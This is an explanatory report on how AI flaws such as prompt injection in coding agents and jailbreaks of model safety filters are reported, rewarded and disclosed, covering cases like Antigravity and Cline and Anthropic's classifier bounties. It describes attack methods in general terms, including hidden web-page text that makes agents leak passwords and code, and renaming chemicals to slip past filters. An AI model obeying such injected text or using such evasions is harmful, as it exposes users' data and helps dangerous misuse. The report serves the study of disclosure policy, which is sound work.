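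Researchers also publish flaws that companies have accepted and fixed. Rehberger's posts on Claude Code and Copilot concern flaws with CVE entries, and he describes two of the flaws in Amp, another coding agent, as fixed. Guan published flaws that three companies had paid him for but kept quiet about, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported. These researchers normally end a project by publishing, and the company's response mainly affects when they publish and how much detail they include. Rehberger took the OpenHands flaw out of a conference talk that spring because there was no fix yet, and he withheld the text of his Windsurf attack because it still worked.

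Other cases come closer to what critics describe. In 2024, Rehberger reported several flaws in Grok, xAI's chatbot, that would let an attacker manipulate its answers and leak information. He answered the company's questions for weeks, but xAI decided the findings weren't vulnerabilities and closed every report as "Informational". He gave this as his reason for publishing.

*Takedown* (2025) covers 15 security issues that researchers reported to companies that make coding agents. Two were duplicates, and two led to fixes with CVE entries. The companies called some of the others intended behavior and declined to fix them. The paper attributes this largely to the companies' rules, which exclude attacks that begin with something the user does, such as searching the web or copying a project. The researchers published anyway and argued that users do these things every day. But academics are expected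 to publish, so they would probably have published whatever the companies decided.

### Google's list of known flaws in Antigravity

In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a program for writing code with AI agents. It is based on Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed. Rehberger found that it still had the flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May. In Embrace the Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he describes five flaws, including ways to steal data and run commands on the user's computer.

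After researchers started sending in reports, Google published a list of known issues, including data theft and code execution by prompt injection through Antigravity's browser agent. Google doesn't pay for issues it already knows about, so reports of these flaws earned nothing while its engineers worked on fixes.

That rule makes sense for an ordinary bug, but "data theft by prompt injection" covers a whole category of bugs. Thacker's three leaks would all belong to it, and each needs its own fix. A researcher who found a fourth way to get data out of Antigravity couldn't expect to be paid for it, even if Google's engineers hadn't thought of it. The list did tell users about the danger, though, which Google could have kept to itself.

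Researchers published their findings without waiting for fixes. PromptArmor, a security company, found that a web page with instructions in tiny type could make Antigravity collect the user's passwords and code and send them to an outside site. It published the attack in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* about a week after researchers had begun reporting problems, and noted that Google relied on a disclaimer. Another researcher found a leak through images, posted it on Twitter, and wrote that Google had called it intended behavior.

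Google did accept other reports about the same product. According to CyberScoop, Pillar Security reported a flaw on January 6, 2026, that let an attacker run code even with Antigravity's Secure Mode on. Google patched it on February 28 and paid a bounty. In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) describe three more flaws, which they published only after Google had fixed the last one. They also mention two that Google did not fix because it didn't think they crossed a security boundary.

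These few cases suggest that exclusion affects when researchers publish. They waited when Google agreed to fix a flaw and published sooner when it didn't. But the flaws weren't equivalent, since Pillar had broken a specific safeguard, as Guan had with Copilot. The quick publications also came in the days after launch, when many people were testing the product and anyone who waited risked losing the credit.

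### Whether publishing does more good than harm

Publishing can make a company act. Adnan Khan found that an attacker could hijack the AI system Cline used to sort incoming issues, then steal the credentials for releasing new versions of the product and send malware to millions of developers. In *Clinejection*, Khan says he tried several times to contact the company and that it fixed the flaw only after he went public. Publication may also have prompted OpenHands to reply to Rehberger on the day of his post, but he had emailed the developers the day before and isn't sure which of the two they were answering. He has said that one purpose of the series was to expose unresponsive companies.

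Publishing also helps users who hear about the flaw. When the security company Mindgard published an unpatched flaw in the coding tool Cursor, it advised people to open unfamiliar projects only on an isolated machine. Few users read such posts, though. Suppose 100,000 people use an agent, and 2,000 of them read about a flaw and turn off the risky feature. The other 98,000 are no safer, and any attacker who reads the same post now knows how to attack them.

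Attackers can move quickly once a flaw is public. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports that a programmer proposed a public fix for a web library and saw probes for that bug on his own server within ten minutes. But keeping a flaw quiet doesn't guarantee safety. Czarniak (2026), of the security company Mandiant, reports that attackers now first exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch. That average covers only conventional software flaws that attackers did exploit, so it doesn't show how often they would find a given flaw on their own.

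How much a post about prompt injection helps attackers depends largely on how specific it is. Attackers already know that coding agents obey hidden text, so learning that one more agent does so helps them little, but seeing the exact wording helps them more. Rehberger described the Windsurf flaw but left out the text, which seems sensible because users learn what to avoid and attackers still have to do some work.

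Publishing a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions is much harder to defend. Windsurf's users could protect themselves by switching to another tool, but the likely victims of a chemical weapon can do nothing about the chatbot. The only benefit would be pressure on the developer, and anyone could use the jailbreak until the developer responded.

Google says "we buy bugs, not silence" and that it doesn't try to control what researchers disclose or how, and it often comments on drafts. To get a reward, researchers must give Google time to fix a flaw before they publish, which gives it some leverage over timing. An excluded flaw earns no reward, so Google can only ask for cooperation. It asked Rehberger for drafts of the Jules posts, and he sent them a week ahead. He had heard nothing about the fixes when he published, according to Embrace the Red's *Google Jules*.

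### Reporting without pay

Some researchers report flaws when they have little prospect of a reward, and many of them struggle to get an answer. Three separate sources reported the same kind of leak to Windsurf in 2025: Rehberger in May, the security company Tenable (2025) in July and its competitor HiddenLayer (2025) in August. HiddenLayer followed up after two weeks, still had no response in September, and published in October. Tenable also published before there was a fix. Security companies can justify this work without a reward because a published finding advertises their services, but Tenable and HiddenLayer were repeating work that Windsurf had already received.

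Sometimes there is no inbox for security reports. Rehberger could reach Manus's developers only through ordinary customer support, according to Embrace the Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*. They replied, but he never learned whether they would fix the flaw.

Rich Barton-Cooper of the AI safety organization MATS and Adam Gleave of the nonprofit FAR.AI write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

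Their case draws partly on their own experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak for xAI's model and emailed it to the address the company gives for reporting model problems. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

They also tried the feedback tools that Google recommends instead of a bounty. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgment and can't track the complaint. A second form, for illegal content, has a notice that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools collect details about a single bad answer and have no place to explain how the jailbreak works, which is what a researcher with a universal jailbreak needs to report.

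Gleave's organization tests models for several developers and has contacts at many others, so companies will at least listen to it. Even so, he says, companies dispute the severity of its findings, choose their own deadlines and don't promise to act. Without personal contacts, the organization would often have struggled to get a jailbreak to the right team.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's explanation for the silence is an inference. Legal scholars have warned that a company may avoid recording its models' risks because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. They also point out that OpenAI at first supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm and later withdrew that support. This shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that anyone at xAI ignored an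 email because of it. Ignoring the email would not remove the record of it, and in court an unanswered warning about chemical weapons might look worse than an answered one. They acknowledge that an understaffed safety team would explain the silence equally well.

Both authors find jailbreaks professionally and want companies to pay for them, so they have an interest in the outcome. That doesn't make the account of the xAI email less credible, but the account covers only one email to one company.

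Anthropic has since opened an unpaid channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its model Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement, and researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. They can also tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. If Anthropic published how many reports arrive and how many are good, outsiders could compare the results with those of its paid programs to see how much people will report for free. The comparison would be rough because the paid programs look for different jailbreaks.

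### Staying silent

Unreported findings leave no record, so the evidence about them is indirect. When Longpre and colleagues talked to researchers who study AI flaws, many didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one applied to their finding. Others had found a flaw that affected several developers and asked the team where to send it. Often they had to send it to several places, each with its own form. Of the forms the team examined, one has seven fields and another has 53. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the burden probably reduces reporting, which is plausible, but they didn't count the reports that people gave up on.

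Legal risk could also keep researchers from reporting. They have to ask a model for forbidden content to find out whether it will produce it, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. Many companies promise safe harbor for security research, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the security program excludes them. A researcher could conclude that reporting a jailbreak means admitting to a violation. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared let people report anonymously.

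The law can discourage people from reporting a flaw. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, even keeping a copy as evidence may be a crime, and few of the reporting systems explain what to do in that case. Someone who finds this flaw by accident therefore has good reason to tell nobody, although it is one of the flaws developers most need to know about.

Legal threats don't always keep researchers quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a researcher who published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and present the case as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break their promises. They also note that Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels, though they don't cite a case of this happening.

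### Whether researchers leave AI

The claim that exclusions drive researchers out of AI has the least evidence. The formula for expected pay implies that a hunter who depends on the money won't look for flaws that a program is sure to reject. But she might stop looking for a chatbot's jailbreaks and search its website for access-control bugs, which the company would pay for. This would support the critics' complaint that bounties pull people toward ordinary bugs, but it wouldn't mean that she had left AI.

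Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that capable testers "may already be opting out". They base this on comments about an OpenAI bounty for jailbreaks in biology, where one Hacker News user wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". That user turned down one program because of its secrecy terms, and didn't mention pay, the program's exclusions, or having stopped studying AI.

Some evidence, however, suggests that some researchers stay in the field. A year after Google excluded jailbreaks from its bounty, it reported that a great deal of research on them was under way and that academics and bug hunters kept asking for more AI flaws to be in scope. In August 2026, almost two years after xAI dismissed his reports on Grok, Rehberger published an attack, which he says works 80% of the time, on a safety feature of Claude Code. But researchers who stayed are easier to find than those who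 quit, and someone who quit in 2024 wouldn't have been asking Google for a wider scope.

Google's payments for AI flaws have also grown quickly, and more new researchers joined its bounties in 2025. This growth makes a mass departure unlikely, but a smaller group of specialists could still have left. For example, a program could lose all ten of its experts on model behavior and still triple its valid reports if 200 newcomers joined and used AI tools to find access-control bugs.

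Report counts also leave out people who never joined. A chemist who could judge whether a chatbot's weapon instructions would work may never have heard of a bug bounty. If she looks at one, sees that it excludes jailbreaks and decides not to take part, no platform will have any record of her. The loss from excluding people like her could be large, but counts of reports and payments can't measure it.

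Bounty platforms could test part of the claim with records they already have. They could compare researchers whose first AI report was accurate but out of scope with similarly experienced researchers whose first AI report earned a reward. If the first group submitted far fewer AI reports over the next year but kept reporting other bugs, that would be real evidence of researchers leaving AI bug hunting. It wouldn't be conclusive, because researchers who earn rewards may be better at finding AI flaws and so have more reason to continue. The best comparison would be between similar reports sent shortly before and after a program changed its scope.

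### Safe harbor, a shared form and a clearinghouse

Most of the proposed remedies address problems other than pay. The simplest is for companies to extend safe harbor to good-faith research on model behavior, whether or not they pay for the findings. A company could require researchers to use their own accounts, report promptly and keep dangerous output private. Google's prohibited use policy already makes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes.

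One drawback of a broader promise is that a user caught asking for weapon instructions could claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to report their findings promptly would help companies tell the two apart. A company's promise doesn't bind the police, however, so it wouldn't protect someone who kept illegal images from prosecution.

A second remedy is a single reporting form for all developers. Longpre and colleagues built one called FLARE-AI, which accepts every kind of flaw. The first questions are whether the flaw has already harmed someone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes to the last question gets guidance on which authority to contact instead of going through the normal process.

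The reporter's other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a thorough report can have up to 30. The form then suggests recipients based on the model the reporter names, and she chooses which developers, government agencies and incident databases get a copy. She can also download the report and send it herself. The system doesn't store reports, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers.

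FLARE-AI would have saved work for the researchers who had to file the same flaw with several companies. It should also make it easier to find where to report a flaw, though its builders haven't yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster. It doesn't pay researchers, and it can't make a company read their reports. If Barton-Cooper had used it, xAI might still have left his jailbreak report unanswered, but other organizations would have had a copy.

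Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. When a flaw affects several companies, CERT/CC helps them agree on fixes, keeps the details private for a limited time and then publishes an advisory. FLARE-AI already sends reports into that process.

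The AI clearinghouse would accept jailbreaks all year and grade them against a standard drawn up with the developers. It would notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a delay for repairs, the researcher could publish, and would receive a bounty from a fund the developers pay into. This would help with most of the reasons researchers publish early or stay silent, including lack of pay. Companies would also no longer grade jailbreaks of their own models, which they have a motive to play down.

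The clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submits a report, which would put off people who want to stay anonymous. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which criminals and intelligence agencies would want to steal. The companies that paid for it might try to influence its grades.

The hardest case is a flaw that has no complete fix. CERT/CC's deadlines work because a company can usually patch a conventional bug within a few months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers can often do something comparable for jailbreaks, because some methods use a few examples to block a whole class of them. Where that fails, publishing the jailbreak after the deadline would make a working attack public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms while the prompts and harmful answers stay secret. The clearinghouse would also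 publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. A developer that never replied to reports would then have a public record of long delays, but only if it had agreed to take part.

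## Invited programs that pay for jailbreaks

Public bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks, partly because a company can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same or when it has paid for enough of them. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks, but in separate programs where researchers apply for a place and everyone attacks the same target.

### How to define a jailbreak worth paying for

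Suppose a bakery trains its chatbot to keep ten recipes secret and wants to know how easily customers can get it to reveal them. It gives researchers ten questions, one about each recipe, and offers a reward for a single method that gets the chatbot to answer all ten in detail.

In its first program, Anthropic judged whether an answer about weapons was detailed enough by comparing it with an unrestricted copy of the chatbot's answers to the same questions, as *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains. Language models listed the facts in the unrestricted copy's answers and checked the submitted answers against those lists. An answer passed if it contained at least half as many of the listed facts as the unrestricted copy gave on average. For example, if the copy gave ten on average, an answer needed at least five.

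The fixed questions make severity easier to grade. A method is more severe if it gets answers to nine questions rather than three, or detailed answers rather than vague ones. Detail matters because the tricks that get a request past a filter often make the model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one such trick and to 32% with another.

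Reproducing a jailbreak is easier too. Participants attack a copy of the model that the company provides, so the company can check its own logs instead of reconstructing what they did from a video. The company also has less need to require a minimum success rate, like OpenAI's 50%, because someone who gets an answer once can keep it.

A fixed set of questions doesn't determine which jailbreak methods are duplicates. Anthropic pays only for novel methods and decides for itself what is novel. A company that pays only the first person to succeed doesn't have to judge whether methods are duplicates.

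Twitter had tried to score model behavior in public several years earlier. In August 2021, it released the code of the algorithm that cropped photos in users' feeds and offered prizes of up to $3,500 for the best demonstrations that it harmed people. Entrants chose which harm to demonstrate, and judges scored the entries on a published scale that included the type of harm and the number of people affected. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the algorithm favored faces that were younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Because Twitter ranked the entries against one another, it didn't need a fixed test of success. It could also publish everything, because people could do little damage with a biased cropping tool.

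### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic's programs test its Constitutional Classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers and block those about certain weapons. Anthropic trains these filters on examples that a language model generates from a written list of what to allow and block.

| Program | Top reward | Target | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | $15,000 | Filters it had not yet released | By invitation |
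| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Newer unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | By invitation; closed May 18 |
| Anthropic, terms of March 2026 | $35,000 | The filters on its latest model | By application at any time |
| OpenAI, mid-2026 | $25,000 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | By application; open about three months |

According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the May program was invite-only so that staff could reply to submissions quickly. Participants then moved to a new program on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a continuous program focused on biological threats. Accepted researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement, receive the questions and get free access to a test model. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale according to an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

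*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes OpenAI's program, which paid $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that cleared all five of its biological safety questions. The program required a non-disclosure agreement and accepted people with experience in security, biosecurity or AI red teaming (attacking a system to test it).

### What Anthropic's tests found

Most of the evidence about these programs comes from Anthropic, which has published detailed results from testing its own product. About 800 people applied to its first program, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, ethical judgment and available time. Only 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours over two months, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400.

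None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail an unrestricted model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as that model gave, the most successful participant answered only six questions across all their reports. However, the filters in this test would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which no company could accept in a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points compared with Claude without filters, but the participants never attacked it.

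Anthropic paid participants $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about their working hours. The rest comes to roughly $20 an hour, or between $12 and $28 because the hours are uncertain. That is modest pay for skilled work, so many participants probably had other reasons to join.

The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants rephrased a question so innocently that the answer was little more than general knowledge. Others got the model to write long answers, which scored higher because they mentioned more of the listed facts. In the bakery's case, a participant could ask how people usually make rye bread, or request 5,000 words about baking. The teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example do the same thing when they drill pupils for the test.

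Anthropic later raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for methods that got answers to every question and less for those that got only some, and added a 5% bonus for each answer at least three quarters as detailed as an unrestricted model's. It also stated more clearly that it wanted detailed, actionable answers. These changes encourage participants to find more serious jailbreaks, but a long, rambling answer can still score well.

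One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after a filter had flagged the answer. So a program aimed at model behavior also found a conventional flaw with a discrete fix.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the filters that covered chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking it in a week. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid $20,000 for the universal one, $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight questions and a total of $25,000 to the other two winners. Anthropic announced the first prizes two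 days after the contest opened, so some people started without any promise of money.

The public found in a week what 183 invited researchers had failed to find in two months, but this doesn't show that open programs work better. The public contest used different filters, which were probably less strict. It also graded answers automatically and let people keep trying, while most participants in the invited program could submit a report and revise it only once.

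In later rounds of the invited program, Anthropic tested four designs on eight questions each.

| Filter design | Queries | Methods that answered at least six questions | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
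| Production version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The second design was a response to the attacks on the first. If the bakery had one filter for requests and another for answers, a customer could ask the chatbot to call flour "snow" and the oven "the volcano", and the second filter would read what looks like a story about snow and a volcano. Attackers did much the same with Anthropic's filters by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavorings. The new filter reads each answer together with the request, so it can detect the code.

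These findings were important if a finding's importance depends on whether it would change a product's design. Bounty participants don't deserve all the credit, because government testers in the UK and the US also attacked versions of the system, as did Gleave's organization, FAR.AI.

It is less certain how much stronger the filters became. Even if the production version were no better than the design before it, there would be a nearly even chance that testers found at most one serious method in 198,000 queries. The three newer designs together let through 8 serious methods in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, which is better evidence of progress. However, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between rounds.

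Finding no universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The one serious method against the production version took only 30 hours to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

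### Advice from the UK agencies

In September 2025, before these results, the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published principles for such programs in a post titled *From bugs to bypasses*. The post uses the term "safeguard bypass" for jailbreaks and similar attacks, and its advice covers both bounties and unpaid programs.

A program should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should first review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* adds that developers need mature security and disclosure processes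 first, or they may mishandle the reports.

A fixed set of questions satisfies the first principle well, and a company that reviews its own safeguards avoids paying outsiders for weaknesses it already knows about. But the agencies left the most disputed matters for further research, including what incentives to offer, how to judge severity, what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models, and how open programs should be.

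The agencies suggested a hybrid program that anyone can join but that gives trusted testers extra access. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, supports something similar. He points out that few people have the necessary skills, which favors private programs, but that many researchers learn those skills in public ones. A narrow public program can also help a company find people to invite to a private one. Parsons is chief operating officer of Intigriti, which sells both public and private programs.

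### The company's questions and grades

In these programs, researchers look only for ways to get answers to questions the company has chosen, and small changes to those questions can greatly affect the results. In Anthropic's first program, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. A different set of ten questions could have made the same filters look much stronger or weaker.

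The focus on universal jailbreaks also leaves out narrower ones. Anthropic's reason is that building a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes the steps are independent, though a real attacker could keep retrying the difficult ones. The need for reliable help is a good reason to prioritize universal jailbreaks for complicated weapons, but a narrow jailbreak may be enough for a criminal who needs only one piece of working code.

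The company also grades the answers, and it would rather announce that nobody broke its safeguards. In the public contest, Anthropic alone decided which of the four successful methods was universal and therefore worth $20,000. Its automated grader also made mistakes and refused to grade about 10% of the answers to one question. Anthropic disclosed these problems, regraded some answers and paid two people who hadn't qualified for a prize. There is therefore no sign that it cheated anyone, but outsiders have to rely on its own account.

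Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Appeals seem easy to arrange. Publishing a full rubric would be risky because it lists the facts a useful answer about a weapon should contain. A company could publish the passing score and the rules for partial payment while keeping the facts private. Anthropic now shows participants old questions with their rubrics and says this has improved submissions.

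Time limits can also distort the results. If the public contest had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody cleared all eight questions. Its May 2025 program lasted about a week, though the current one has no end date.

Entry rules are harder to assess. Anthropic rejected about half the applicants to its first program, and 222 of those it invited never became active. Sharma and colleagues say the group included motivated newcomers. But the May 2025 program asked for experienced red teamers or people with a record of finding jailbreaks, so a chemist who could judge a weapon recipe might not have qualified.

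### The secrecy agreements

Participants in Anthropic's program may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they can't discuss the questions, filters or models, or describe a jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar OpenAI rule that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models may therefore not be free to warn those companies or a government. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* instead asks researchers to report a shared vulnerability to every affected AI company. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

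The company itself can pass on the warning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members actually share. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a warning reached the other companies.

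There are good reasons for some secrecy and for vetting. Participants learn which of their answers about a weapon are detailed enough to pass, and that feedback would be very useful to someone trying to build the weapon. Without it, as Anthropic points out, that person would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. A public program with the same questions and feedback could therefore help people build weapons.

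This argument applies to exact prompts, harmful answers and grades, but much less to general descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues describe how attackers renamed chemicals and scattered pieces of a forbidden request through computer code. If Anthropic can safely publish that, a participant could safely publish the same level of detail once the company has responded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal would allow this and also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. It would keep most of the protection and remove the worst effects of secrecy.

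Broad secrecy may also force the company to pay larger bounties. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a company can pay less when researchers gain recognition from their findings. Participants who can't mention a finding get no public recognition, so the company has to attract them with money, and those who care more about their reputation may stay away.

### The open channel for cyberattack jailbreaks

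Anthropic has tried a more open approach for cyberattacks. It released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

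Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Anthropic announced the channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks at the same time.

Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) had reported the company's claim that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. Amazon's finding doesn't contradict this, because the jailbreak it found was narrow. But researchers in a bounty for universal jailbreaks have little reason to look for narrow ones, and a narrow one led to the product being off the market for 19 days. Anthropic may have been right that universal jailbreaks are more dangerous, but the government acted on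 a different view of the risk.

The new channel is unpaid, but it has none of the biological program's entry or secrecy rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of outside pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are more or less severe than biological ones, and the timing supports them. But a difference between the two dangers could also justify different rules. Defenders can use a report of a cyber jailbreak to find and patch the software at risk, while people's vulnerability to a biological weapon can't be patched in the same way.

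Anthropic also published an early draft of a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

| Measure | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools can do the same |
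| Breadth | Works for many kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Works on the first or second try | Takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is informational, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

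This measure is sensible, and OpenAI similarly refuses to pay for information that is easy to find with a search engine. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which had just argued that Amazon's finding was minor because weaker models could do the same thing. The scale makes that argument part of the grade. It helps that other companies are involved in the drafting, though they also sell AI models or access to them.

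On Anthropic's scale, assessors can raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated one but never lower it. They may raise it because the company has no fix available in the near term. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty rewards a flaw outside its listed categories only if there are discrete steps to fix it. A jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop would therefore be more serious on Anthropic's scale but less likely to earn money from OpenAI.

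The scale would be a poor basis for setting bounties, however. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores low on discoverability because criminals are unlikely to find it soon. One already posted on social media gets the full discoverability score, even though reporting it takes a few minutes. A company that based payments on the scale would therefore pay less for the harder discovery. The scale is better suited to deciding how urgently to respond.

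Anthropic's biological program offers pay without the right to publish. Its cyber channel allows publication but doesn't pay, while ordinary security bounties often offer both. Anthropic's two programs also differ in subject and vetting, so comparing the reports they receive can't show which difference matters most.

A fairer test would keep the cyber channel open and start paying for jailbreaks above a certain severity. If the number of serious reports hardly changed, publication was probably enough incentive. If it rose sharply, the unpaid channel had been missing people who wanted money. Anthropic would also learn how many worthless reports the money attracted. Such reports are the main reason to expect that paying everyone would be worse than paying a vetted group.

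## Grants, retainers and research partnerships

Researchers in Anthropic's invited program earn a reward only if they break something. A sponsor can instead pay researchers before they have found a flaw, or pay for their time regardless of the results. The sponsor then bears the risk that they find nothing.

### Paying for the search

In the earlier hypothetical, a researcher has a 5% chance of finding the architectural flaw in 100 hours. To match the $28 an hour she can earn from access-control bugs, the company could either post a $70,000 bounty and accept 90% of architectural reports or give her a $2,835 grant. The two offers pay the same on average, but she would earn nothing from the bounty about 24 times in 25, whereas the grant would cover her rent whether or not she found the flaw.

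The company can afford that gamble more easily than she can. It could fund 20 such searches for about $57,000, and if they are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one finds the flaw. One researcher would need a year of full-time work to make as many attempts. The grant may also cost the company less than a bounty, because she would probably want extra pay for accepting the bounty's long odds. In return, the company accepts a 36% chance of spending $57,000 and finding nothing, and that chance is higher if all 20 people try the same tricks.

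Once she has the grant, she can earn more by looking for other bugs. If the company also offers its usual $20,000 reward for the flaw, further searching is worth $8.10 an hour to her, while access-control bugs still pay $28. If she cared only about money, she would keep the grant and go back to access-control bugs. The company would struggle to catch her, because an honest search also fails 95% of the time. If it believes that half its grantees do the work and one reports finding nothing, its estimate of the chance that she searched should fall only from 50% to about 49%.

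A sponsor who pays a researcher in advance needs a way to check her work. It can ask for notes on what she tried, have her work on a system that logs her attempts, or fund her again only if her notes were good. It can also choose researchers who want to know the answer anyway, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in their case for fixed wages.

A paid tester's notes let the company check her work, and they also record attacks that failed. Bounty programs receive reports almost entirely from people who think they have succeeded. If a paid tester spends 60 hours trying to steal mail through calendar invitations and fails, her notes give the company some evidence of how well its safeguard against that attack works.

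### The choices besides pay

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which studies harm from algorithms, examined whether bug bounties could work for problems such as discrimination. Its researchers broke a program down into choices they call design levers, which *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reproduces. Under the lever for pay, researchers may get only recognition, a bounty, a contract that pays them "regardless of findings", or a salary.

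The other levers include who may take part, what is in scope, how long the program runs, when researchers can publish and whether the company has agreed to the testing. Another is access, which ranges from "closed box", where researchers have only what the public has, to "open box", where they may also see code or internal documents.

A sponsor can change one part of a research program without changing the others. Anthropic's biological program combines a bounty with vetted participants, a narrow scope and secrecy. If Anthropic replaced the bounty with salaries and changed nothing else, participants would have steadier incomes but would still investigate the same questions. A foundation could also pay for tests of a model whose developer ignores jailbreak reports, though the researchers would still need legal protection.

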